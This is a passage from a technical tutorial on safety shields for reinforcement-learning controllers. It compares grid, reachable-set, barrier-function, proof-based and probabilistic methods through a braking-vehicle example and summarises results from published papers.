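If each cell for the braking vehicle covers 1 m of distance and 1 m/s of speed, the game removes every cell. The lowest speed interval contains both a vehicle at rest and one rolling at 0.9 m/s. The rolling vehicle needs about 8 cm to stop, which may take it into the next cell. It is then at rest, but its new cell also includes speeds above zero, so the game must again allow for it rolling. The environment can therefore move it forward cell by cell until it hits the obstacle. Smaller cells don't help, because the lowest interval always contains some speeds above zero.

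The designer can solve this problem by adding separate cells for a vehicle at rest. The table shows the distance the shield then requires at 10 m/s, for distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s.

| Cell size | Cells for a moving vehicle | Distance required at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m by 1 m/s | 2,000 | 16 m |
| 0.1 m by 0.1 m/s | 200,000 | 10.5 m |
| exact condition | – | 10 m |

The extra distance arises because at every step the environment can place the vehicle at the near edge of its cell and the top of its speed interval. With the coarse grid, the shield would treat 12 m as a position from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

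Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells. If the obstacle is another car whose speed is also divided into 200 intervals, the fine grid grows to 40 million cells. Brorholt and colleagues tested a similar problem, in which one car follows another. Halving the width of the cells increased their number about eightfold, from 190,000 to 1.5 million, as expected with three variables.

### Sampling the transitions or proving them

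Two short equations give the braking vehicle's transitions. For many other systems, no algorithm can determine exactly which cells can be reached from a given cell in one step. Brorholt and colleagues therefore place evenly spaced sample states in each cell, simulate one step from each, and record where the simulations end. With *n* samples per variable and *k* variables, this takes *n*ᵏ simulations per cell and action.

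One experiment compared sampling with a tool that computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible next state. In the test, a player must keep a ball from ever coming to rest, and can hit it every 0.1 seconds if it is at least 4 m high. On the same grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling took 19 minutes and the guaranteed method took 41 hours. On a grid with a quarter as many cells, the guaranteed method couldn't prove that a safe strategy exists.

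Only the slower method proves that the shield is safe. Sampling may miss a transition, and the shield may then permit an action that leads to an unsafe cell. With two samples per variable on the coarser grid, Brorholt and colleagues found a run in which the ball came to rest. With four, none of a million runs with randomly chosen actions failed, so at 99% confidence, at most about 5 such runs in a million fail.

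Another of their tests shows that such a result reveals little about missing transitions. For an electrical voltage converter on a coarse grid, taking two samples per variable produced a shield that passed every run. Taking three or four samples found additional transitions that made even the starting state unsafe in the game, so the first shield existed only because the sparser sampling had missed them.

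For the braking vehicle, two samples per variable are enough if they lie at the corners of the cell, because the most dangerous state in a cell is the nearest and fastest one. If that state leads to a safe cell, so do all the others. Sampling is less reliable when the danger depends on chance. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates the method and lets the simulator draw random values. If the brakes lose half their force in one step out of 1,000 and the tool repeats each simulation 20 times, it has a 98% chance of missing the fault at any given sample state. The 2023 version could use a worst-case value instead, but someone had to write it into each model by hand.

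The designer must also decide what happens when the system leaves the grid. Uppaal Coshy reports an error by default, but it can instead count leaving the grid as safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe would be a serious mistake for the vehicle. If the grid ends at 20 m/s, the shield could let a vehicle at 19 m/s accelerate towards a collision, because exceeding 20 m/s would count as safe.

### Choosing better coordinates

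A grid works best when the motion runs parallel to the edges of its cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the coordinates before dividing the state space into cells. The height and speed of a ball in free fall change, but its mechanical energy stays constant. A grid over energy and speed needed 650 cells, compared with 520,000 for height and speed, and cut the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

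The same idea works for the vehicle. Full braking leaves the margin *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) unchanged, so if the designer uses the margin and the speed as coordinates, a fully braking vehicle stays in the same margin interval, even when it stops. If one interval starts at zero, the grid finds the exact boundary with cells of any size and needs no separate cells for a vehicle at rest. However, choosing these coordinates requires the stopping formula, which the grid was supposed to make unnecessary.

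Brorholt and colleagues also tried a cart that balances a pole, for which they knew no such constant. They ran the game on a coarse grid for only three steps, which gave a rough outline of the safe states. They then fitted a curve through the middle of this outline and measured the pole's angular speed relative to the curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller reduction than for the ball.

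A large grid also takes up memory on the machine. Uppaal Coshy merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions and stores the result as a decision tree. For one version of the ball, this reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions without changing any permitted action. Half of the original cells described a ball that had come to rest, so they were easy to merge.

### Reachable sets and the nearest safe action

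A shield can also work from the machine's current state, without dividing all possible states in advance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state the machine could be in up to a chosen time, called the horizon. The set covers all available actions and all disturbances within stated bounds. The designer supplies the equations of motion, these bounds and the limits on the actions.

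The calculation keeps track of which action leads to which part of the set. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate or brake by up to 5 m/s², and write its acceleration as 5*α*, with *α* between −1 and 1. If disturbances can change its position by up to 10 cm within a second, its distance from the obstacle after one second is

2 − 2.5*α* + 0.1*β*

where *β* is also between −1 and 1. The shield can choose *α* but not *β*, so it assumes the worst case, *β* = −1. The distance stays positive if *α* is below 0.76. *Action projection* then replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest value of *α* that satisfies the condition.

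The method's main weakness, shared with the one-step check in the section on motion, is that it guarantees safety only up to its horizon. Holding the speed (*α* = 0) satisfies the condition, but half a second later only an *α* below −1.24 would avoid a collision within the next second, and no such action exists.

Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either having a separate fail-safe planner take over when the shield finds no safe action, or requiring every plan to end in a safe state, such as standing still. For the vehicle, a suitable plan is to apply the chosen acceleration for half a second and then brake fully to a stop. Without disturbances, the shield then replaces a proposal to hold the speed with a deceleration of 2.85 m/s², which is the exact answer.

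The calculation is harder when the motion is nonlinear or the safe actions fall into separate groups. For nonlinear equations, the method computes a slightly larger set than the true one, so it may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the optimization needs an extra yes-or-no variable to choose a side. The time to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

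The table shows average projection times in three of Kochdumper and colleagues' tests.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car | 5 | 2 s | 140 ms |
| Simulated car in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 43 ms |
| Simulated drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 4 ms |

The drone was fastest because its safe actions formed a single convex region, so it needed no yes-or-no variables. Its average time fits well within a 20 ms step, but as with the SMT solver, the slowest call could still exceed it. The racing car needed seven 20 ms steps on its onboard computer. In the traffic test, the policy collided in 10 of 2,000 scenarios without the shield and in none with it. The shielded policy also reached its goal slightly more often. With a horizon of 0.8 seconds, the basic guarantee would not prevent the crash in the braking example, where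 even full braking takes two seconds.

A shield can remain safe even if its calculation is slow. Kochdumper and colleagues reserve a fixed time for the calculation, predict all the states the machine may be in when that time ends, and plan from those states. If the calculation is late, the machine continues with its previous safe plan or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the vehicle's plan ends at rest, it stays safe until a new one is ready, which leaves plenty of time for the calculation.

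The time to compute a reachable set grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by up to 32. The designer can compute sets in advance for different regions of states, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of cells in a grid does. The designer can leave out variables that don't affect the motion. For example, a car handles the same way wherever it is, so the regions only have to cover variables such as its speed.

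### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the search through future states with a single number. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or more in the states the shield should keep to and negative elsewhere. From every state where *h* is zero or more, some available action must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*κh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *κ* is a positive constant. When *h* is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the system stays in the set.

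In many machines, the action *u* enters the equations of motion linearly, in the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. The condition is then linear in *u*. At each step the shield solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*κh*(*x*) and the limits on *u*

Here *u*ₚ is the action the policy proposes, and ∇*h* lists how fast *h* changes with each state variable. This problem, called a quadratic program, has only as many unknowns as the machine has controls, so a solver can usually solve it very quickly.

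The obvious choice for the vehicle is *h* = *d*, but this doesn't work. The distance changes at the rate −*v*, whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant, so the condition places no limit on the acceleration. The function *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) does work. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*κh*/*v* − 1)

At 10 m/s and 12 m from the obstacle, *h* is 2. With *κ* = 1 per second, the vehicle must brake by at least 4 m/s², and with *κ* = 2, by at least 3 m/s². With *κ* = 5, it may hold its speed, but only for the moment, because the condition tightens continuously as the obstacle gets closer.

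A shield that acts only every half second can't tighten the condition continuously. If the vehicle holds its speed for that long, *h* falls from 2 to −3 and a crash is unavoidable. The designer can instead require that *h* at the next step be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. With a fraction of zero, this is the test from the section on motion. With one half, the vehicle must brake by about 3.9 m/s², so it starts braking earlier but keeps a larger margin. In this form, the condition is no longer linear in the action.

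Finding *h* is the hard part, especially when the actions are limited. The straight-line rule from the section on motion, *h* = *d* − 2*v*, fails because braking is limited. When *h* reaches zero, the condition requires a deceleration of at least *v*/2, so with brakes limited to 5 m/s², the optimization problem has no solution at speeds above 10 m/s.

The same happens if the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the function with *b* = 5 still gives a reserve of 2 m at 12 m, although the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop. With *κ* = 1, the shield requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², which the vehicle can't deliver. Barrier functions can also conflict. If a truck follows closely, one function may require strong braking while another permits only gentle braking.

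Kochdumper and colleagues, who propose a competing method, acknowledge that barrier functions can guarantee safety indefinitely if the surroundings don't change. They object that suitable functions are hard to find, that measurement errors and limits on the actions are difficult to include, and that the functions usually exclude many safe states. The last objection doesn't apply to the vehicle, because *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) excludes only states from which a crash is unavoidable, but it does apply when the designer has to settle for a simpler function. Researchers also learn barrier functions from data, but a learned function needs its own proof.

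### Proofs turned into runtime checks

The fourth method asks an expert to write down a rule for safe actions and prove it correct with a computer. The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that contain both decisions and differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate it with a train that must stop before a point *e* on the track. The statement to prove has the form

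Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe

It means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe holds after any number of rounds. In each round the controller chooses an action (Ctrl), and the train then moves according to its equations for at most *T* seconds (Plant). Here the controller may always brake with deceleration *B*. It may accelerate by *A* only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*

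where *x* is the position of the train. This is the acceptance test from the section on motion, with *e* − *x* as the distance. For the vehicle, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², this requires 17.35 m to the obstacle, so at 12 m it may only brake.

The expert also has to supply an *invariant*, a condition that every round preserves. For the train, it is the stopping condition *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*. The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, implies safety, and holds after each round. A proof assistant, such as KeYmaera X, checks every step. The result covers all positive values of *A*, *B* and *T*, and so every train that fits the model. It also covers every moment between decisions, and rounds of varying length.

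A tool called ModelPlex does the logical reasoning beforehand, so the shield needs no proof assistant during operation. ModelPlex produces a formula of real arithmetic without "there exists" or "for all", which the machine can evaluate directly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex in a study of safety rules for self-driving cars.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarizes how Fulton and Platzer used such formulas for learning agents in 2018. A *controller monitor* checks whether the proved model permits the proposed action. A *model monitor* checks whether the machine has moved as the model predicts. If the vehicle brakes fully for half a second but slows only from 10 to 8.5 m/s, it is decelerating at 3 m/s² instead of 5, and the model monitor reports the mismatch. If braking began with 12 m left, this warning comes too late, because the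 vehicle now needs about 12 m to stop and has only about 7.4 m.

The monitors can check a finished policy or supervise training from the beginning. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), their early feedback can make learning considerably faster. In states the model doesn't cover, the monitors can still supply a reward that draws the system back towards safety, but they no longer guarantee safety.

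Feng and colleagues extend the method to machines whose behaviour is only partly known. In one example, the train responds to a command *u* with an acceleration of *θu* + *φ*, where *θ* and *φ* are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as it measures the train's real acceleration. The expert has to prove the rule only once, for all possible bounds.

The printed rule for this example has two errors, however. It multiplies *u* by the upper bound on *θ*, which is cautious when the train accelerates but overestimates its braking. Suppose *θ* is really 1, its upper bound is 1.5, and *φ* is known to be 0. With the train moving at 10 m/s and 12 m left, the rule accepts a command to brake by 2 m/s² because it calculates a deceleration of 3 m/s². After half a second, the train has 7.25 m left but needs 8.1 m to stop.

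The other error affects a train that would stop before the round ends. A train moving at 1 m/s, 16 cm from the end point, needs 16.7 cm to stop when braking at 3 m/s², but the rule calculates 15 cm and accepts the command. The acceptance test in the section on motion has the same gap. If the vehicle would stop within the step, the test must also require *d* ≥ *v*²/(2|*a*|). A sound proof assistant can't accept the model as printed, and catching such errors is one of the best reasons to use a proof assistant.

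Even with a proof assistant, an expert has to find the invariant and the rule for safe actions, and often has to guide the proof as well. For a drone among obstacles, this can be a research project. The rule must also permit enough actions for the system to do its job. A rule that only allowed a train to brake would be easy to prove safe, but it would prevent the train from ever leaving the station.

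### Compared with LTL modulo theories

As the number of state variables grows, a grid soon becomes too large, while reachable sets become slow to compute more gradually. Barrier functions and proofs work with formulas, so extra variables mainly make the right formula harder to find. The computation time for Boolean abstraction depends mainly on how many literals share variables.

LTL modulo theories is the weakest of the five for complicated motion because its decidable form can't directly link the next speed to the current one. A sampled grid needs only a simulator, which may contain bounces, switches and arbitrary program code. Reachable sets and proofs work directly with differential equations, and barrier functions work best when the action enters those equations linearly.

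Grids require the least expertise, since the designer mainly chooses ranges and cell sizes. Boolean abstraction is also automatic once the requirement is written, and if no shield is possible, related tools can show why. If a proof fails or a search for a barrier function finds nothing, the designer doesn't know whether the machine can't be made safe or the right formula hasn't been found yet.

During operation, looking up a cell or evaluating a proved formula takes the least time. A barrier function requires solving a small optimization problem, and projection with reachable sets requires solving a larger one. A shield for LTL modulo theories can be nearly as fast as the fastest methods if it uses stored functions and a quantifier-free partitioner.

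The methods can also be combined. An expert can prove in differential dynamic logic that full braking preserves *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). The designer can then use this condition as a literal in LTL modulo theories, alongside rules about deadlines and sequences. The check for safe actions must still ensure that the next state satisfies the literal, as the substitution in the section on motion does.

All five approaches assume that disturbances have a limit. If a gust of wind can have any strength, no action is safe against every gust. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) points out that a shield blocking every action with any chance of later harm may then block most actions. The designer has to accept a small probability of failure instead.

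### Adding memory to a set of safe states

Of the five, only LTL modulo theories directly accepts a rule about several steps. The others keep the machine within a set of states, and states made up of distances and speeds don't record the past. The designer can add that record by translating the rule into an automaton and treating the automaton's state as another state variable.

Suppose a vehicle that exceeds 10 m/s must be at 5 m/s or less at one of the next three steps. The automaton starts in *free* and moves to state 3 when the speed exceeds 10 m/s, meaning three steps remain. It counts down to 2 and then 1, returning to *free* as soon as the speed is 5 m/s or less, or entering an error state if time runs out. If the speed exceeds 10 m/s again during the countdown, the earlier deadline still applies.

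Full braking takes off 2.5 m/s per step, so each state of the automaton has its own speed limit:

| Automaton state | Safe speeds | Safe distances |
|---|---|---|
| *free* | up to 10 m/s | at least *v*²/(2*b*) |
| 3 steps left | up to 12.5 m/s | at least *v*²/(2*b*) |
| 2 steps left | up to 10 m/s | at least *v*²/(2*b*) |
| 1 step left | up to 7.5 m/s | at least *v*²/(2*b*) |

Full braking from any of these sets leads into the set for the next automaton state, so the shield always has a legal action. It permits an action if the new speed and distance lie in the set for the resulting automaton state. A vehicle at 10 m/s on a clear road may accelerate to 12.5 m/s, but it must then brake fully for three steps.

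The speed limits depend on both the rule and how the vehicle moves. Checking the rule alone would allow the vehicle to accelerate to 15 m/s, and from that speed it can't slow to 5 m/s in time. If the rule allowed only two steps, the vehicle could never exceed 10 m/s, because two steps of full braking reduce its speed by exactly 5 m/s.

Each method represents the automaton's state differently. A grid needs a copy of its cells for every automaton state, which makes 800,000 cells here instead of 200,000. With reachable sets, the speed limit at each future step becomes another boundary that changes with time. If the automaton could take different paths within the horizon, the optimization needs more yes-or-no variables to distinguish them. Barrier methods need one function per automaton state, and the designer must check that the new state's function isn't negative when the automaton changes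 state. In a proof, the countdown is an ordinary program variable, and its speed limits become part of the invariant.

A policy that trains with the shield should also receive the automaton's state. Otherwise, it would receive the same input for a vehicle at 8 m/s whether the vehicle was free to continue or had two steps left to slow down. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner observes the states of both the environment and the shield.

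This construction works for any safety rule with a finite automaton, but the number of automaton states can grow very quickly with the length of the rule. The designer still has to find the safe set for each state.

### Matching the method to the problem

| Feature of the problem | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules about sequences and deadlines, with simple motion or a known safe set | LTL modulo theories | The designer must supply the conditions that describe the motion |
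| Two or three state variables and a simulator, but no usable equations | Grid with sampled transitions | Tests can miss rare transitions, so there is no proof |
| Two or three state variables, known equations and a need for proof | Grid with proved transitions | Computation may take days, and coarse cells may make every state look unsafe |
| Obstacles that the machine discovers as it moves, with about four to ten state variables | Reachable sets with action projection | Every plan should end in a safe state, and projection may take too long |
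| A known safe set, motion that is linear in the action, and very short steps | Control barrier function | The function must remain valid under the real limits on the actions |
| One design used in many machines with different masses, brakes or step lengths | Proof in differential dynamic logic | An expert must find the rule and the invariant |
| Constants in the equations that the machine can measure during operation | Proof with adjustable bounds | The rule must use the cautious bound for braking as well as for acceleration |
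| Complicated motion and a rule that spans several steps | Any set-based method with an automaton | Each automaton state needs its own safe set |
| Disturbances without a firm limit | Probabilistic shield | Some risk of failure remains |

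## Allowing for uncertain dynamics and imperfect sensors

The braking vehicle's shield has so far treated its readings as exact. Suppose the distance sensor is accurate only to 0.2 m. If it reads *m*, the true distance *d* may lie anywhere between *m* − 0.2 and *m* + 0.2, and the stopping condition has to hold for all of these distances:

∀*d* (*m* − 0.2 ≤ *d* ≤ *m* + 0.2 → *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*))

The shortest distance is the most dangerous one, so this simplifies to *m* − 0.2 ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). At 10 m/s, the sensor must now read at least 10.2 m. If it reads 12 m, the vehicle must brake at 3.05 m/s² instead of 2.85 m/s² during the next half second.

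The simplified condition no longer contains *d*, so the designer can use it as an ordinary literal in LTL modulo theories. The rule against right turns applies when *dᵢ* ≤ *Tᵢ*. It must apply whenever the true distance might be that short, so the literal becomes *mᵢ* ≤ *Tᵢ* + 0.2. Subtracting the 0.2 margin from the limit would make the robot less safe.

Adding margins may make a requirement with limits on both sides impossible to meet. Suppose a robot has to stay between 1.0 and 1.3 m from a wall. With a margin of 0.2 m on each side, its reading must be at least 1.2 m and at most 1.1 m, which is impossible. The designer needs either a sensor accurate to 0.15 m or better, or a wider band.

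### When margins add up

Each source of error needs its own margin. The table adds them one at a time for a vehicle whose speedometer shows 10 m/s.

| Uncertainty added | Smallest distance reading with a permitted action |
|---|---|
| none | 10.00 m |
| distance accurate to 0.2 m | 10.20 m |
| speed accurate to 0.3 m/s | 10.81 m |
| brakes deliver only 4.5 to 5 m/s² | 11.99 m |
| distance reading up to 20 ms old | 12.19 m |

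At a reading of 12 m, the first three errors leave the vehicle only the option of braking almost fully. Once the fourth is included, no action satisfies the condition. The vehicle is probably still safe, since the errors would all have to be near their worst at once for it not to stop in time. The shield should brake fully anyway, but can no longer guarantee that the vehicle will stop in time.

A shield can also be left with no permitted action if it uses only the latest sensor reading. Suppose the speed and brakes are known exactly and the sensor reads 10.2 m at 10 m/s. The true distance is at least 10 m, so the shield permits full braking. After half a second, the vehicle is moving at 7.5 m/s and needs 5.625 m to stop. If the true distance is now exactly 5.625 m, the sensor may read 5.425 m. Based on this reading alone, the true distance could be as little as 5.225 m, so no action passes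 the check. But the earlier reading rules out any distance below 5.625 m. A shield that keeps only the distances consistent with both readings can therefore continue braking and still guarantee safety.

### Errors without a hard bound

A neural network that estimates position from camera images may occasionally be wrong by any amount. No safety margin covers every error, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action can lead to several next states, each with a given probability.

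In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They replace the neural network's single estimate of the aeroplane's position with a set of possible positions. *Conformal prediction* uses images with known positions to make the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe from every position in the set.

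Raising the probability makes the sets larger. If a set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, the shield may have to block both a left turn and a right turn. Large sets can therefore leave no permitted action, just as large margins can.

The 99% holds only if the calibration images resemble those the aeroplane will encounter, but the shield changes where the aeroplane goes and therefore which images it encounters. If both sets of images came from the same distribution, Scarbro and colleagues' intended guarantee for a single action would follow easily, but it would still assume perfect perception in later steps.

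Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that the dynamics are known and estimate from labelled data how often the network confuses one state with another. They give each error rate an interval instead of a single value. The shield then tracks which probabilities for the true state are consistent with all observations so far. For a limited number of steps, every action it allows meets a stated lower bound on safety, provided the true error rates lie within the intervals.

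This guarantee contains two probabilities. One is the chance of an accident in a run. The other, the *confidence*, is the chance that the data gave correct intervals. If the intervals are incorrect, the bound on accidents may be wrong for every run.

### Safe at each step, unsafe over the run

A shield that is 99.9% safe at each step sounds reliable. Over 1,000 steps, however, this supports a bound of only

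0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% for the whole run. At 50 Hz, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound of this form for shields with perfect perception. If every permitted action has a risk of at most *λ* and the shield never runs out of actions, the chance of an accident within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ. The real chance may be much lower. But to guarantee 99% safety over 1,000 steps in this way, the designer must limit the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

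Even the 37% bound holds only if the risk is at most 0.1% at each step, whatever happened before. If 0.1% is only the average over all runs at each step, every run could contain exactly one accident, with the accidents spread evenly over the 1,000 steps.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues show how checking each action separately can fail to keep total risk within a limit. In a version of their example, a machine passes three points, and its total crash risk must not exceed 20%. At each of the first two points, it can take a shortcut with a 10% crash risk or a risk-free detour. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. Taking one shortcut gives a total risk of 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 27.1%. A shield that accepts any action adding at most 10 percentage points to the crash risk over the rest of the run permits both shortcuts,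 because each adds only 9.

A risk budget solves this problem. The safest run has a risk of 10%, which leaves 10 percentage points under the 20% limit. The first shortcut uses 9 of them, leaving 1. The shield blocks the second shortcut because it would use another 8.1. This is less than 9 because the machine reaches the second shortcut only 90% of the time.

A shield can observe only the current run. Suppose a machine enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room, it can take a safe action or one that always causes a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that crashes in both is not. If the policy chooses the crashing action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. Heck and colleagues use this case to prove that no shield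 can keep every policy within such a limit and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

Their solution is to take risky decisions from a log of the actions the policy would choose, permit them one at a time, and recompute the worst case before adding each one. In the example, the shield would permit the fatal action in whichever room came first in the log and block it in the other. In one simulated delivery task with a 20% risk limit, the unshielded drone crashed with probability 24%, and a shield with separate checks changed nothing. A shield that excluded all avoidable risk allowed 21% of the drone's choices, while the shield built from the log allowed 66% and used the full 20% risk limit.

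The shield may grant new permissions only between runs. If it granted them during a run, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the machine entered, and every run would end in a crash, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

Heck and colleagues assume the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each probability with an interval estimated from samples. It then computes the shield by solving a game in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.

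In the previous section, 20 simulations had a 98% chance of missing a brake fault that occurs once in 1,000 steps. If they miss it, a shield built on the observed frequencies would assign the fault a probability of zero. The robust method instead computes an upper limit on the probability, which at 95% confidence is 17% after 20 samples without a fault and 0.37% after 1,000. But the confidence has to cover all transitions together, so each one needs a wider interval. With 10,000 transitions, the limit after 1,000 samples without a fault rises to 1.3%.

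The shield uses these intervals to manage a risk budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%. An action makes the robot slip with a probability between 10% and 20%, and after a slip the best possible strategy still has a 20% risk of an accident. In the worst case, the slip uses 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% of risk. If *x* is the budget the robot keeps when it doesn't slip, the shield requires

0.04 + 0.8*x* ≤ 0.05

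so *x* is at most 1.25%. A shield that used the midpoint of 15% as the slip probability would allow 2.35%. If the true probability were 20%, the total risk would then be 5.9%, which breaks the limit.

The method assumes that the designer can sample every action in every state of a finite *safety abstraction*, a model that keeps only what matters for safety. It also needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability below which no transition exists. Assuming a minimum is risky because setting it at 1%, for example, would rule out the brake fault by definition.

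Under these assumptions, the requirement can be any safety formula in LTL, the limit covers the whole run, and the shield always has a permitted choice. With 95% confidence from the tests, this guarantee also holds for the real probabilities. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, the shield admits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. This is consistent with the two-room example because the policy here has to specify how it will divide its risk budget. Before entering a room, for instance, it might reserve the whole risk budget for the first one. An ordinary policy doesn't specify this, so the designer has to retrain it or add a rule that divides the budget.

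The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level in every case where they could be built. Shields based on observed frequencies often fell short of it when there were few samples. In one Pac-Man version, small samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. As the number of samples increased, the rewards approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities.

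The measured safety levels are weak evidence on their own, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes and three repetitions. Even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the risk of a violation in each episode could still be about 6%, so the case for these shields depends on the proof.

### Safe sets learned from data

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn a set of safe states instead of a table of probabilities. The set is a *probabilistic control-invariant set*, which means that from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for *N* steps with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

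The algorithm is designed for systems whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state and action, called features, with unknown weights. It starts with all states that satisfy the safety rule. Working backwards from the last step, it uses recorded transitions to estimate each state's chance of staying in the set, and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. It then removes every state whose result is below 1 − *ε* and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until there are no more states to remove.

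The data used to build the safe set can't also certify it, because the algorithm may have kept states that looked safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test the finished set on fresh, independent data. If it passes, it has the stated property at a chosen confidence level. Their shield also needs an initial safe set, and new test data each time the set is enlarged.

For continuous states, the algorithm evaluates a grid of points and subtracts a further amount for the gaps between them. This amount is the number of features times their steepest slope times the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point. In the published experiment, with 108 features, it comes to about 10 even after scaling the features down. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, the theorem would certify no state. The experiment used a hand-tuned margin for the data, so its results are for a related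 heuristic that lacks the theorem's guarantee.

The test was a version of MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Without a shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the position and speed limits throughout, compared with all 30 with the shield. This was true for both learning algorithms. However, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast motion that the climb requires.

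The shielding algorithm is written for *N* = 1, so even a certified set would guarantee safety only one step at a time. With *ε* = 0.1%, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe throughout a 4,000-step training run would be about 2%.

### When the estimate changes during training

A shield can also learn the transition probabilities while the policy trains. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, they update the estimates and build a new shield. It permits an action if the estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action passes, it permits those closest to the safest one.

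This design doesn't guarantee safety over a full run, because the default estimator has no statistical guarantee, the shield doesn't count risks already taken, and 5% of training actions are random and ignore the shield. In a simulated aircraft task, the final policy still had an 8.3% risk. Building a new shield every 250 episodes raised this to 12.9%. Cautious estimates make rarely visited states look dangerous, so the shield can keep the aircraft on a familiar route when an unfamiliar one would be safer.

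The number of steps the shield looks ahead also matters. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a delayed risk, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and had an accident in 40% of episodes, as it did without a shield. At 100 steps, the shield blocked that road and the accidents stopped.

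Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model of the transitions altogether. Their method trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. When the policy's plan exceeds its cost budget, the shield mixes in the action the critic considers safest. The expected cost then stays below the budget plus

2Δ/(1 − *γ*)

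where Δ is the critic's largest error and *γ*, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later costs. If *γ* is 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. The cost limits in the tests were 5 and 10, so a small error would make the guarantee useless. The largest error over all states is also very hard to measure, because it may occur in a state the machine has never visited.

Expected discounted cost also differs from the probability of violation. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, a collision after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can have a low expected cost and still crash late in most runs.

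In six simulated tasks, the method usually stayed below the cost limit, including during most of the training, but occasionally exceeded it in the two hardest tasks. The printed formula for the implementation appears to contain an error, because it takes the smaller of the policy's budget for an action and the critic's estimate of the action's cost, while the definition takes the larger. Under the printed formula, a policy could get a dangerous action past the shield by assigning it a small budget.

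### Continuous states and LTL modulo theories

| Method | States it can handle | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Error margins in LTL modulo theories | continuous readings | the whole run, while errors stay within bounds |
| Scarbro and colleagues | finite, with camera images as input | a single action, if calibration images are representative |
| Scarbro and Mangal | finite | a limited number of steps, with a stated confidence |
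| Heck and colleagues | finite, with known probabilities | the whole run |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | finite safety abstraction of a possibly infinite system | the whole run, with a stated confidence |
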